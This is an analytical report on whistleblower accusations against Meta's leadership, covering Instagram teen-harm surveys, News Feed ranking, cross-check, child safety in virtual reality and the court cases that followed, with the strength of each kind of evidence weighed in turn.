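# Whistleblower accounts of Meta's leadership and their bearing on its AI ambitions

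## How Meta is run and what kinds of insider evidence exist

Meta Platforms, known as Facebook until October 2021, is an American technology company based in Menlo Park, California. It owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Since 2020, a series of former employees have accused its leaders of knowing about serious harms to users, hiding them, and misleading the public and the US Congress. They are whistleblowers, meaning current or former insiders who disclose alleged wrongdoing to regulators, lawmakers, courts or the public. Meta disputes their accounts. The dispute now matters beyond social media because Meta, under the same chief executive, says it is building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work.

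An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps in the latest count, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), and the company had 66,775 employees at the end of September 2026, 15 per cent fewer than a year before. Its revenue for 2025 was just under $201 billion, and Newsday put its market value at about $1.5 trillion in March 2026. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of the $64.60 billion total for the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta can show more advertisements to people who use its apps more, which is why the whistleblowers so often discuss "engagement", the company's term for how much people click, post, watch and reply. Meta also makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses in a division called Reality Labs, where two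 of the main witnesses worked.

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook in 2004 as a student at Harvard and has run it ever since, as chief executive and, since 2012, also as chairman of the board. Sheryl Sandberg, in effect his second in command, was chief operating officer from 2008 to 2022 and built up the advertising business. Alexandr Wang joined in June 2025 as chief AI officer. He had co-founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI systems.

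Meta has dual-class shares, with ten votes for each Class B share and one for each Class A share. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Class B, which gave him 60.8 per cent of the votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The non-voting Class C that the company plans for January 2027 would not change this. He therefore has founder control, the power to win shareholder votes alone. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) quoted him on the company's aim of "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

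### The witnesses

Outsiders can see what Meta publishes and how its apps behave, but they mostly cannot see its internal research or find out which executives read it. Haugen (2021) centred her case to the Senate on this problem in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, arguing that regulators had no access to the company's own safety data and so had to take its word. Former employees fill part of that gap, but each can report only what they were in a position to see.

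Arturo Béjar had the closest view of Meta's leadership. Until 2015 he led the engineering and product teams responsible for keeping Facebook's users safe. According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023), he reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Zuckerberg, and he took part in product reviews with Zuckerberg and Sandberg every six months. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to the Instagram team working on "well-being", a much less senior position, though he could still write to the executives he knew.

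Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, also claims direct knowledge of Zuckerberg's conduct. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* reports that she told senators Zuckerberg personally led the company's effort to enter China.

The researchers worked further from Zuckerberg and closer to the users. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) describes six years of studying what happened to people on Facebook Marketplace, in religious groups and in virtual reality, while company lawyers reviewed the work. *Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) describes leading research on the safety of young people in virtual reality. Both researchers can speak with some authority about what the research found and what managers did with it, but they are weaker witnesses than Béjar to what Zuckerberg knew or wanted. Haugen matters less for what she saw in meetings than for the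 internal documents she copied before she left.

| Witness | Job | Years at the company | Direct access to | Where and when they spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Zhang | Data scientist | 2018–2020 | Data on fake accounts and fake political activity | Internal memo that BuzzFeed News reported (September 2020); the Guardian (April 2021); UK Parliament (October 2021) |
| Frances Haugen | Product manager, civic misinformation, then counter-espionage | 2019–2021 | Her teams' work; internal research and discussions, which she copied | Wall Street Journal, Securities and Exchange Commission and Senate (autumn 2021) |
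| Arturo Béjar | Head of user safety and security engineering; later a consultant to Instagram | 2009–2015, 2019–2021 | Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other executives; Instagram's user surveys | Senate (November 2023); federal court in Oakland (August 2026) |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams | Director of global public policy | 2011–2017 | Senior executives; policy work on China and other countries | Memoir *Careless People* (March 2025); Senate (April 2025); her own lawsuit (June 2026) |
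| Jason Sattizahn | Researcher on user safety, latterly in virtual reality | 2018–2024 | Research data; instructions from managers and lawyers | Washington Post and Senate (September 2025) |
| Cayce Savage | Researcher, youth safety in virtual reality | 2019–2023 | Research on children's use of headsets | Senate (September 2025) |
| Attaullah Baig | Head of security, WhatsApp | 2021–2025 | WhatsApp's security systems and internal tests | Complaints to US regulators (2024–2025); federal lawsuit (September 2025) |

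Other insiders besides these seven have come forward. Sattizahn thanked five other past and current Meta employees who took part in the same disclosure. The seven had all left before Wang arrived in June 2025, so none of them saw the current AI leadership at work. Their accounts bear on Zuckerberg and, for older events, on Sandberg.

### Grades of evidence

It makes more sense to judge a whistleblower's claims about Meta one by one than to accept or reject them all, as much of the public argument does. The same witness can be very reliable on one point and little better informed than a newspaper reader on another.

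A contemporaneous document is a record made at the time of the events, such as Béjar's email of 5 October 2021. He sent it to Zuckerberg and other senior leaders on the day Haugen testified to Congress (Fortune, 2023), to warn them about the harm that teenagers reported on Instagram. The email is very strong evidence that Béjar warned them, and of when. It is weaker evidence of how much harm there was, because that depends on the surveys behind it. Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the previous seven days, and later lowered the figure to about 13 per cent.

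Someone also chooses which documents reach the public. In response to Sattizahn and Savage, a Meta spokesperson told Fox News that their claims were "nonsense" built on selectively leaked documents, and that the company had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety. The number of approved studies doesn't rebut a claim about what lawyers removed from them. But the concern about selection is fair, and litigation can partly address it because a court can order a company to hand over the remaining documents.

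First-hand recollection is what a witness remembers seeing, hearing or doing. Béjar testified that Zuckerberg never replied to the email, and that he could not recall Zuckerberg failing to respond to him before, though it might have happened. The weight of a recollection depends on the witness's access, how much time has passed and what the witness risks by lying. Knowingly making a false statement to Congress is a federal crime, which gives Senate testimony some weight, but no opposing lawyer cross-examines the witness at a hearing, as one can at a trial. Béjar has now testified in both settings, and NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) described him as a linchpin of the case that a group of states brought against the company.

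Hearsay is a report of what somebody else said, offered as proof that it was true. Sattizahn told senators that for years managers had informed staff that the order to put growth and engagement first came from Zuckerberg. He can vouch for what staff heard, but not that Zuckerberg gave the order. PBS (2025), drawing on the Washington Post, reported that a teenage boy interviewed in Germany told Sattizahn about sexual propositions from strangers on Meta's headsets, and that Sattizahn's supervisor then ordered the recording deleted. Sattizahn's account is hearsay about the propositions but first-hand evidence of the deletion order, which is the more damaging of the two for Meta's leadership.

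A witness's inferences about events after they left the company are weaker evidence still. Wynn-Williams told the Senate that one could draw "a straight line" from Facebook's briefings of Chinese officials on AI to China's development of AI models for military use. Roll Call took this as a reference to a Reuters report on Chinese researchers who had built on Llama, a language model that Meta released for anyone to download. Wynn-Williams left in 2017, and the first Llama came out in 2023. She may well know what happened in the briefings, but she is relying on public reports when she connects them to Llama. Meta's spokesperson called her testimony as a whole "divorced from reality", without distinguishing what she said about the briefings from what she inferred about later events.

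Court findings are another kind of evidence, because someone without a stake in the outcome has heard both sides. A jury's finding in a civil case means the jurors thought a claim was more likely true than not. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the winning side, gives the total as $375 million, based on 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. But juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell from the verdict which witness or document persuaded them.

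Judges usually give reasons for their findings. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who presided over both phases of the same case, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage. In law, a public nuisance is a condition that harms the community at large. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the judge found Meta had intentionally used features such as endless scrolling and autoplay to keep users, especially teenagers, on its apps for longer. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the ruling, and a higher court could still overturn either.

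On 26 August 2026, about a week into the states' trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to change its apps for teenagers. The deal covered 48 states and needed the court's approval, according to The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). It ended the trial without a verdict, so it decided nothing about the facts. The size of the offer is some evidence that Meta feared losing, but it isn't evidence for any particular thing that Béjar or anyone else said on the stand.

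### Three separate charges

The whistleblowers make three accusations that commentators tend to run together. Each needs its own proof.

The first charge is that Meta's leaders knew of harm and carried on. Proving it requires showing that the harm was real, that particular leaders knew of it, and that they turned down a workable remedy. Haugen made this charge most plainly when she told the Senate that the leadership knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but refused because doing so would reduce profits. Béjar's email helps show that leaders knew of the harm, but it does much less to establish the other two points. Meta usually responds to the third point by saying it has introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families.

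The second charge is that they misled outsiders. Evidence for it must include a statement to the public, investors or Congress, and some sign that the speaker knew it was misleading. Sattizahn accuses Zuckerberg of lying to Congress by denying that the company instructs its teams to focus on engagement. Either charge can be true without the other. A company might publish its own alarming research in full and change nothing, which would be callous but not deceptive. It might also exaggerate its record on a harm it was working hard to reduce.

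The New Mexico jury dealt with the two charges separately. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The finding on statements directly addresses the second charge, and the finding on practices comes close to addressing the first, though the verdict was against Meta as a company and not against Zuckerberg or any other leader.

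The third charge is that Meta punished those who spoke. Wynn-Williams makes it directly in the lawsuit she filed in June 2026 (Cooper, 2026, *'Careless People' author accuses Meta of 'punishing' whistleblower*), and Baig's lawsuit makes a version of it too. Wynn-Williams's lawyers also assert that Meta has monitored her speech and associations (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*). These are allegations in a complaint, and the New Mexico findings don't address them.

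Retaliation is also weaker evidence for the other two charges than it may seem, because a company can go after a former employee whether her story is true or false. In Wynn-Williams's case, Meta argued that it was enforcing a contract she had signed. The third charge, retaliation, matters most for the supply of evidence. If speaking out means years of litigation, fewer former employees will do it, and regulators will learn less about what goes on inside the company.

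## The disclosures of 2020 and 2021

Sophie Zhang was a junior member of Facebook's fake engagement team, which dealt mostly with spam. In her spare time, she began checking whether the fake activity in her data also served politicians. Facebook fired her in the autumn of 2020, and on her last day she posted a memo of several thousand words to the company's internal forum. In it she described governments or ruling parties using fake accounts in Azerbaijan and Honduras, and coordinated campaigns around candidates or elections in Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador, India, Spain and Ukraine, according to ETCentric's *Ex-Facebook Scientist Reveals Slow Action on Fake Accounts* (2020). In India and Ecuador, she found coordination but could not clearly tell who was responsible, as Ortutay (2021) reported in *Facebook whistleblower*.

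Much of the activity in Honduras and Azerbaijan relied on Facebook Pages, which are meant for businesses, groups and public figures. Facebook allows each person only one personal account but many Pages. The operators exploited this loophole by giving Pages invented names and stock photographs to make them look like ordinary users, then using them to post thousands of comments.

Zhang told a committee of the UK Parliament that Facebook took eleven and a half months to remove a network promoting the president of Honduras, and that nine of those months passed before anyone began an investigation (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). She had personally briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity. In July 2019, Facebook removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages and linked some of the activity to people who managed social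 media for the Honduran government (Gleicher, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras*, 2019). Zhang wrote in the memo that the operators were back within two weeks at a similar volume (quoted in Information Age, *Facebook whistleblower*).

In Azerbaijan the delay was more than a year. In October 2020, about a month after the memo became public, Facebook announced the removal of 589 accounts, 7,665 Pages and 437 Instagram accounts. Gleicher's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2020) traced the network to the ruling party's youth union and noted that its members seemed to post in shifts during weekday office hours. Local monitors cited in Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) said the problem persisted after the removal.

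Zhang's facts are unusually well supported for a whistleblower's, because Facebook's own notices confirm what the networks were and who ran them. Ortutay wrote that the company has disputed the facts' importance but not their accuracy. Facebook replied that it had specialised teams for this work and had taken down more than 150 networks, about half of them domestic. Zhang compared this to a spouse who, asked whether they did yesterday's dishes, replies that they always prioritise the dishes. The comparison is fair, because the number of networks removed does not explain why one that staff had already found stayed up for most of a year.

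Zhang doubted that anyone had protected the fake accounts for the sake of engagement, because they were a minuscule part of Facebook's traffic. Everyone she spoke to thought the situation was terrible, but they could not agree on whose job it was. She told the Joint Committee that most investigations began with outside complaints, and that in these countries there were none. She also guessed that staff hesitated because the Honduran case involved a president. The employees who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for good relations with politicians, and she found that fake accounts with no tie to a political figure were often easier to remove. Around the start of 2020 her managers told her to stop the political work or lose her job. Her account is therefore good evidence of neglect by a vice-president and the managers below him, but it contains little about Zuckerberg.

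### Frances Haugen and her documents

Frances Haugen, who had joined Facebook after someone close to her became radicalised online, faced the same shortage of staff on a larger team. She told the Senate on 5 October 2021 that her last team, in counter-espionage, could handle only a third of the cases it knew about (Rev's transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*). She decided she needed outside help when Facebook dissolved its civic integrity group after the 2020 US election and spread the staff across other departments.

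Before she left in May 2021, Haugen used her phone to photograph tens of thousands of pages of documents on the screen of her work laptop. Much of the material was on internal forums open to staff. She had never worked directly on teenagers' mental health, but she told senators that anyone in the company could read its research on the subject.

Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal group, filed at least eight complaints for Haugen with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Because the SEC polices what listed companies tell investors, the group accused Facebook of misleading its shareholders and compared executives' public statements with internal documents. Haugen also gave the documents to Congress and to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its Facebook Files series on 13 September 2021.

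### What the Instagram surveys measured

The best-known figures in the series come from two sets of slides that Instagram's researchers shared with colleagues in October and November 2019. Facebook published both, with its own commentary on nearly every slide, on 29 September 2021, the day before its head of safety, Antigone Davis, testified to the Senate.

For the study "Hard Life Moments", researchers surveyed 22,410 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*. The commentary in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* describes the procedure. Researchers drew six difficulties at random for each person from a list of 22, which included loneliness, poor sleep and worries about one's body. They asked whether the person had experienced each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram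 or anywhere else. Those who said yes to at least one got follow-up questions about a single difficulty, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact.

Girls who reported no trouble with their body image never saw the question about Instagram and body image, so every "made it worse" figure from this study is a share of people who had already reported the problem.

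The most famous slide carried the headline that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Fewer than 150 girls across six countries had answered the question. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), the company's main rebuttal, reports that about 22 per cent of them said Instagram made things better and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference. That leaves roughly 32.5 per cent who said it made things worse. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points.

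The figures of 13.5 per cent for suicidal thoughts and 17 per cent for eating disorders need the same correction. The first is a share of girls who had already reported suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the second of girls who had already reported eating problems. Fewer than 200 people of any age answered the follow-up questions on suicide and self-injury, so the 13.5 per cent represents at most 26 girls, and probably far fewer. Yet Senator Amy Klobuchar told the hearing that more than 13 per cent of teen girls said Instagram made their thoughts of suicide worse, as if the figure covered all teen girls.

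The other study, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", had two parts. Researchers held interviews and focus groups with 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain, recruited because they were struggling with issues such as body image or low mood. They also surveyed 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers who used Instagram. The survey listed twelve feelings, from loneliness to "feeling like you wanted to kill yourself", and respondents were to tick any they had experienced in the past month. The researchers then asked those who ticked at least one whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram.

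This survey produced the figures of 6 per cent of American and 13 per cent of British teenagers who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram. The researchers had excluded everyone who had none of the feelings and everyone who said none of their feelings had started on Instagram. Facebook said the second exclusion alone roughly doubled the estimates. Sixteen of the 2,605 people surveyed had traced suicidal thoughts to the app, which is about 0.6 per cent, though the company put it at about 1 per cent.

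| Figure | Study | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| One in three girls: body image made worse | Hard Life Moments | Girls who already reported a body image problem |
| 17% of girls: eating problems made worse | Hard Life Moments | Girls who already reported eating problems |
| 13.5% of girls: suicidal thoughts or self-injury made worse | Hard Life Moments | Girls who already reported either |
| 6% (US) and 13% (UK): suicidal thoughts began on Instagram | Teen Mental Health Deep Dive | A subset of those reporting difficult feelings; about 1% of all surveyed |
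| 14% of US boys: felt worse about themselves | Teen Mental Health Deep Dive | Boys on Instagram who answered the survey |
| 5–6% of 14-year-olds: "problematic use" | Separate internal research, as Haugen described it | 14-year-olds, whether or not they had reported another problem |

In the last row, problematic users are people who said both that they had lost control of their use and that it was materially harming their health or schoolwork. Haugen told senators that the true rate of addiction was probably far higher, but that was her own estimate.

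### Which of Facebook's replies hold

The reply about small samples holds for the headline figures on suicide and body image, which were based on a few dozen answers. But Raychoudhury also stressed that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. That was true of the focus groups, from which researchers had concluded that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, but not of the percentages that made the news.

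Raychoudhury's complaint about selective quotation is only half right. She objected that the Journal had not made clear that "one in three" referred to girls who already had body image issues, but the sentence she quoted from the newspaper ended by explaining that the slide summarised research "about teen girls who experience the issues". Instagram's own researchers wrote the slide's misleading headline. Her stronger point is that the newspaper gave too little space to the favourable results. On 11 of 12 issues, more of the affected girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, 51 per cent said better and 13 per cent said worse.

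Facebook was also right that these surveys could not show cause and effect. They recorded what people believed Instagram had done to them, and people are often poor judges of that. But the same objection applies to the 51 per cent who said Instagram eased their loneliness, so the company could not fairly promote that figure while discounting the unfavourable ones. The screening question also biased the results against Instagram, which neither side dwelt on. It excluded girls whose problems Instagram had cured, because they would have answered no, but kept girls whose problems Instagram had caused.

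By late 2019 the company's researchers had told colleagues that a substantial minority of vulnerable girls felt worse for using Instagram, though the surveys don't establish how much harm it did. The newspaper also reported that the research featured in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg. In March 2021, when members of Congress asked him about children and mental health, he said the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with others "can have positive mental-health benefits", according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). Two months later Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Neither remark is plainly false on this evidence, which was mixed, but both left out the unfavourable findings. Facebook had also not given the research to the lawmakers and academics who asked for it.

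During this period, Instagram also ran "Project Daisy", a test that hid the number of likes on other people's posts to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, found that internal documents suggest the company also hoped to improve its reputation. The Journal reported that the tests did not improve teenagers' well-being, and Instagram eventually made hidden likes optional. The episode is slight evidence against the claim that the company always knew how to fix the problem and refused.

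Meta may already have had better evidence on cause. In November 2025, court filings by US school districts suing Meta described "Project Mercury", a study that began in 2019, according to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One employee privately insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, according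 to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*.

The reported result is plausible. In 2018, an independent team led by the economist Hunt Allcott paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave for four weeks and found a small improvement in their well-being. But passages selected by the plaintiffs are not enough to treat Mercury as settled proof. A causal claim would require random assignment, and neither that nor the number of participants has been established. Meta's objection about the media also has some merit, since people who know they have quit Facebook and have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. Researchers would usually address this problem with a better study, which the plaintiffs allege Meta chose not to run.

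The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. If the allegation is accurate, that answer was at best true in a very narrow sense. Mercury tested a week away from Facebook, so Meta could truthfully say it had no such measurement for girls on Instagram without disclosing the closest evidence it had.

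### The 2018 ranking change

Haugen's evidence involves Zuckerberg most directly where it concerns the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open Facebook. Far more posts are available than anyone could read, so software ranks them. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, over passive viewing.

In practice this meant a points system in which, according to the documents the Journal published, a like earned one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment thirty. The points also depended on how close the two people interacting were. The software predicted how likely a user was to respond to each post in each of these ways and moved up the posts with the highest expected score.

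In a simplified example with invented probabilities, suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photograph's expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30, or 0.5. A post that starts a political argument might have a 5 per cent chance of each, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 30, or 1.55. The political post ranks well above the photograph, although the user is much less likely to like it. An angry comment counted as much as a kind one, and Haugen told the Senate that the formula counted an interaction as meaningful even if it was bullying or hate speech.

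Another component, "downstream MSI", estimated how many reactions a post would get from other people if the user reshared it, and raised the ranking of posts that were likely to spread. Internal researchers warned that misinformation, abuse and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. BuzzFeed, the online publisher, complained to Facebook that its staff were ashamed of some of its most successful content there. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now spread furthest.

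In April 2020, Facebook's staff proposed to Zuckerberg a list of what they called soft interventions, which slow the spread of posts without removing any. Haugen testified that he declined to remove downstream MSI across the board, or even just in countries at risk of violence if that would lower the overall MSI figure at all. The company did switch it off that year for posts that its software identified as being about health or politics. Haugen objected that the software missed most such posts, and that the company had safety systems for only two of six languages in Ethiopia.

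She also described requiring people to open a link before they could share it, a remedy that Twitter had found reduced misinformation. She said Facebook held back because reshares made up as much as 35 per cent of what people saw in some countries, and the change would have slowed growth by "a tiny little amount".

Facebook denied that the 2018 change was meant to increase engagement. Zuckerberg wrote after the hearing that the company had made it knowing that people would watch fewer viral videos and spend less time on the app. Time spent did fall, but the internal documents also show that managers worried in 2017 that people were posting and commenting less, and the new formula rewarded comments. The company also pointed out that political division was growing in the United States long before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't address the company's own researchers' finding about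 reshares.

The company did correct parts of the formula. By September 2020 it had cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, and the Washington Post later reported that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active. This shows that Facebook was willing to make a safety change, but its reluctance to make others is harder to explain given that this one apparently did not reduce activity.

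Haugen's documents are strong evidence that Zuckerberg received the April 2020 proposals and limited them. The documents are notes that employees wrote after briefing him, so they record his reasoning only second-hand. They don't show why he cared so much about the MSI figure. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether there was any reason besides the numbers, Haugen answered, "I don't know for certain." Her best theory, worked out with Horwitz, was that staff bonuses depended on MSI, but she stressed that this was only their interpretation.

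Haugen's broader statements on motive were less careful. She wrote in her prepared statement that Facebook "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits", yet under questioning she said she didn't think it had ever set out to build a destructive platform. She blamed the company's structure, in which growth teams worked apart from safety teams and regularly undid their work. Facebook did relax its emergency safeguards after the 2020 election, but her explanation that it "wanted that growth back" was an inference.

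Accused of putting profit first, Facebook said it had spent $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Haugen put the company's profit at about $40 billion a year, so five years of safety spending came to roughly a third of one year's profit. She also testified that 87 per cent of the spending on misinformation went on English, the language of about 9 per cent of users. Facebook replied that such figures left out its outside fact-checkers, many of whom work in other languages. That correction is reasonable, but it doesn't address the missing safety systems in Ethiopia.

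### Cross-check and the securities complaints

The Facebook Files opened with cross-check, a programme of special review for posts by prominent users. Software or a moderator could remove an ordinary user's post at once if it appeared to break the rules, but a post by someone on the cross-check list usually stayed up until better-trained staff had looked at it. Some users were exempt from enforcement altogether. The list had grown to at least 5.8 million people by 2020. In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down. In an internal review that year, employees called the system "not publicly defensible".

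Facebook replied that it had set up the programme to prevent mistakes, had mentioned it publicly in 2018, and was already working to fix its faults. There is a decent case for double-checking before deleting a news report or a president's speech, but it doesn't justify exempting people from the rules or leaving harmful posts up while they wait for review.

Facebook's statements to its Oversight Board are more damaging. The company had set up this panel of outside experts to rule on difficult moderation decisions. In January 2021, Facebook asked the board to review the suspension of Donald Trump, but it did not mention cross-check until the board asked whether his account had received special treatment. When the board requested more detail, Facebook answered that the system affected only "a small number of decisions". After the Journal's article, the board concluded in October 2021 that Facebook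 had not been fully forthcoming. The company conceded that the phrase could mislead, explaining that the number seemed small compared with the millions of decisions it made each day. In a longer review in December 2022, the board found that cross-check served business interests more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had cited to justify it.

The cross-check material is the clearest support in Haugen's documents for the charge that the company misled outsiders. The Oversight Board found the company's statement about the program inadequate, and the company admitted that the wording was wrong. The Instagram research is less clear, because readers have to judge for themselves whether an executive's vague remark was deceptive. Nobody has shown that Zuckerberg approved the wording of the cross-check statement. But Haugen was right about cross-check when she told the Senate that the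 board was "as blind as the public".

No public SEC enforcement action is known to have followed from the securities complaints. The absence of one is weak evidence about their merit, because the SEC investigates in private and often closes cases without announcing it. It would also have had to prove that a particular statement was false or misleading and that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor, which is more than Haugen's critics in the press demanded of her.

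## Later warnings from safety and security staff, 2021 to 2025

On the day Haugen addressed the Senate, Arturo Béjar was trying to reach Facebook's leaders from inside the company. He had returned in 2019 because his daughter and her friends had faced sexual advances and harassment on Instagram since they were 14, and the app had given them little or no help.

Béjar's teams had built tools for this problem before he left in 2015. When a teenager asked for help, the software asked what had happened, how it felt and how strongly, then offered advice to match. The teams had worked out the wording with teenagers. Béjar testified that the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11 to 82 per cent as the tool improved. By 2019 the tools were gone, and nobody on Instagram's well-being team knew about them.

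He had also learned from the earlier work that the company's rules were a poor guide to harm. Well over 90 per cent of the problems people reported broke no rule, and in half of the cases that teenagers found most intense, an outsider could see nothing wrong with the post. Yet when critics raised harm to users, Meta answered with "prevalence", a measure of how often people see material that breaks its rules. That measure may miss harm such as a girl getting unwanted messages from a stranger for a week.

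Béjar's team instead asked users directly, in a survey called BEEF ("Bad Emotional Experience Feedback"). It covered about 238,000 users and asked about the previous week, according to The Record. Among those aged 13 to 15, 21.8 per cent said someone had bullied them and 39.4 per cent said they had compared themselves unfavourably with others. The revised figure for unwanted advances was 13 per cent, little more than half the first estimate but still more than one in eight young teenagers in a single week. All of these figures are self-reported, and the size of the revision shows how much they depend on the method.

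In his email to Zuckerberg and the other executives, Béjar also explained why the company's reporting system missed most of this. About 51 per cent of users had a bad experience in a given week, 1 per cent of those users reported it, and 2 per cent of those who reported it got the material taken down. At those rates, out of 100,000 users, 51,000 would have a bad experience and about 10 would get the material taken down.

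Sandberg replied with sympathy for his daughter but proposed nothing. Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg did not answer. Béjar's contract ended that year. He went public only after government investigators subpoenaed him about the emails in 2023 and he concluded that nothing had changed. That September, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

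He told the Senate in November 2023 that the company had a culture of "see no evil, hear no evil", according to ABC17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*. In August 2026 he told a federal court that it had a similar "don't ask, don't tell" policy on children's safety, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety*.

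Béjar's account offers stronger evidence than most that Meta had a workable remedy. He proposed a button for reporting unwanted contact, private feedback to the sender and regular surveys with published results, and he said none of this would cost Meta much revenue. His teams had already run a version of it. The 82 per cent figure shows that teenagers will use such a tool, but not that it reduces the advances they get. Meta said it had every reason to act on harmful material because users don't want to see it. That may be true of material people complain about, but by Béjar's figures 99 per cent of those who had a bad experience never reported it.

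### Children in virtual reality

Jason Sattizahn's first warnings concerned Facebook Marketplace, where the company planned to give a "trusted" badge to users who uploaded identity documents. He found in his research that fake documents could defeat the check, and he tried to delay the launch. Managers went ahead, and an audit later found that accounts with the badge were more likely than others to belong to scammers. He described this in a further declaration, made under penalty of perjury, that the Senate Judiciary Committee published.

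In 2022 he moved to Reality Labs to study the safety of people using Meta's headsets. Cayce Savage began researching children there the same year. Meta had bought Oculus, the company behind the headsets, in 2014, and Savage says nobody before her had worked full time on whether its software was safe for children. In the headsets' social apps, strangers meet as avatars, computer-drawn bodies that copy their users' movements. They can surround a child or whisper in the child's ear, and a parent in the same room may see and hear nothing.

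In January 2023 Sattizahn launched a survey in which 44 per cent of users reported some harm during the previous three weeks. Most of them reported rudeness (39 per cent of users), but 14 per cent of users reported physical sexual advances, acted out on their avatar. Sattizahn found large differences between women and men.

| Reported in Meta's virtual reality | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 26% | 14% |
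| Verbal sexual advances | 23% | 9% |
| Other sexual behaviour, such as playing pornography aloud | 17% | 7% |
| Anxiety or stress as a result of harm | 47% | 23% |
| Embarrassment as a result of harm | 39% | 17% |

The last two rows probably cover only people who had reported some harm. Senator Klobuchar cited a much higher figure at the hearing on 9 September 2025, saying that 36 per cent of users reported unwanted sexual advances "every time or often". Her figure is hard to reconcile with the table and may also describe a smaller group.

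Savage had no comparable figures for children because, she said, Meta would not let her collect them. She told senators that most of the people she met in virtual reality sounded younger than 13, and that any child in its social spaces would come across something very inappropriate. These are an experienced user's impressions and can't establish how common the harm is. One internal document does support her on age, reporting that 57.5 per cent of teenagers lied about their age on Meta's Quest headset.

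She proposed a study, which staff called Project Horton, of how to establish users' real ages. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Hidden Harms* (2026), Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and then someone cancelled it without explanation. Both witnesses concluded that only Zuckerberg could have overruled Bosworth. But neither saw the decision being made, and Bosworth could have withdrawn his own approval, so the episode is weak evidence that Zuckerberg cancelled the study. It is better evidence that Meta gave up a chance to learn how many children were using its headsets.

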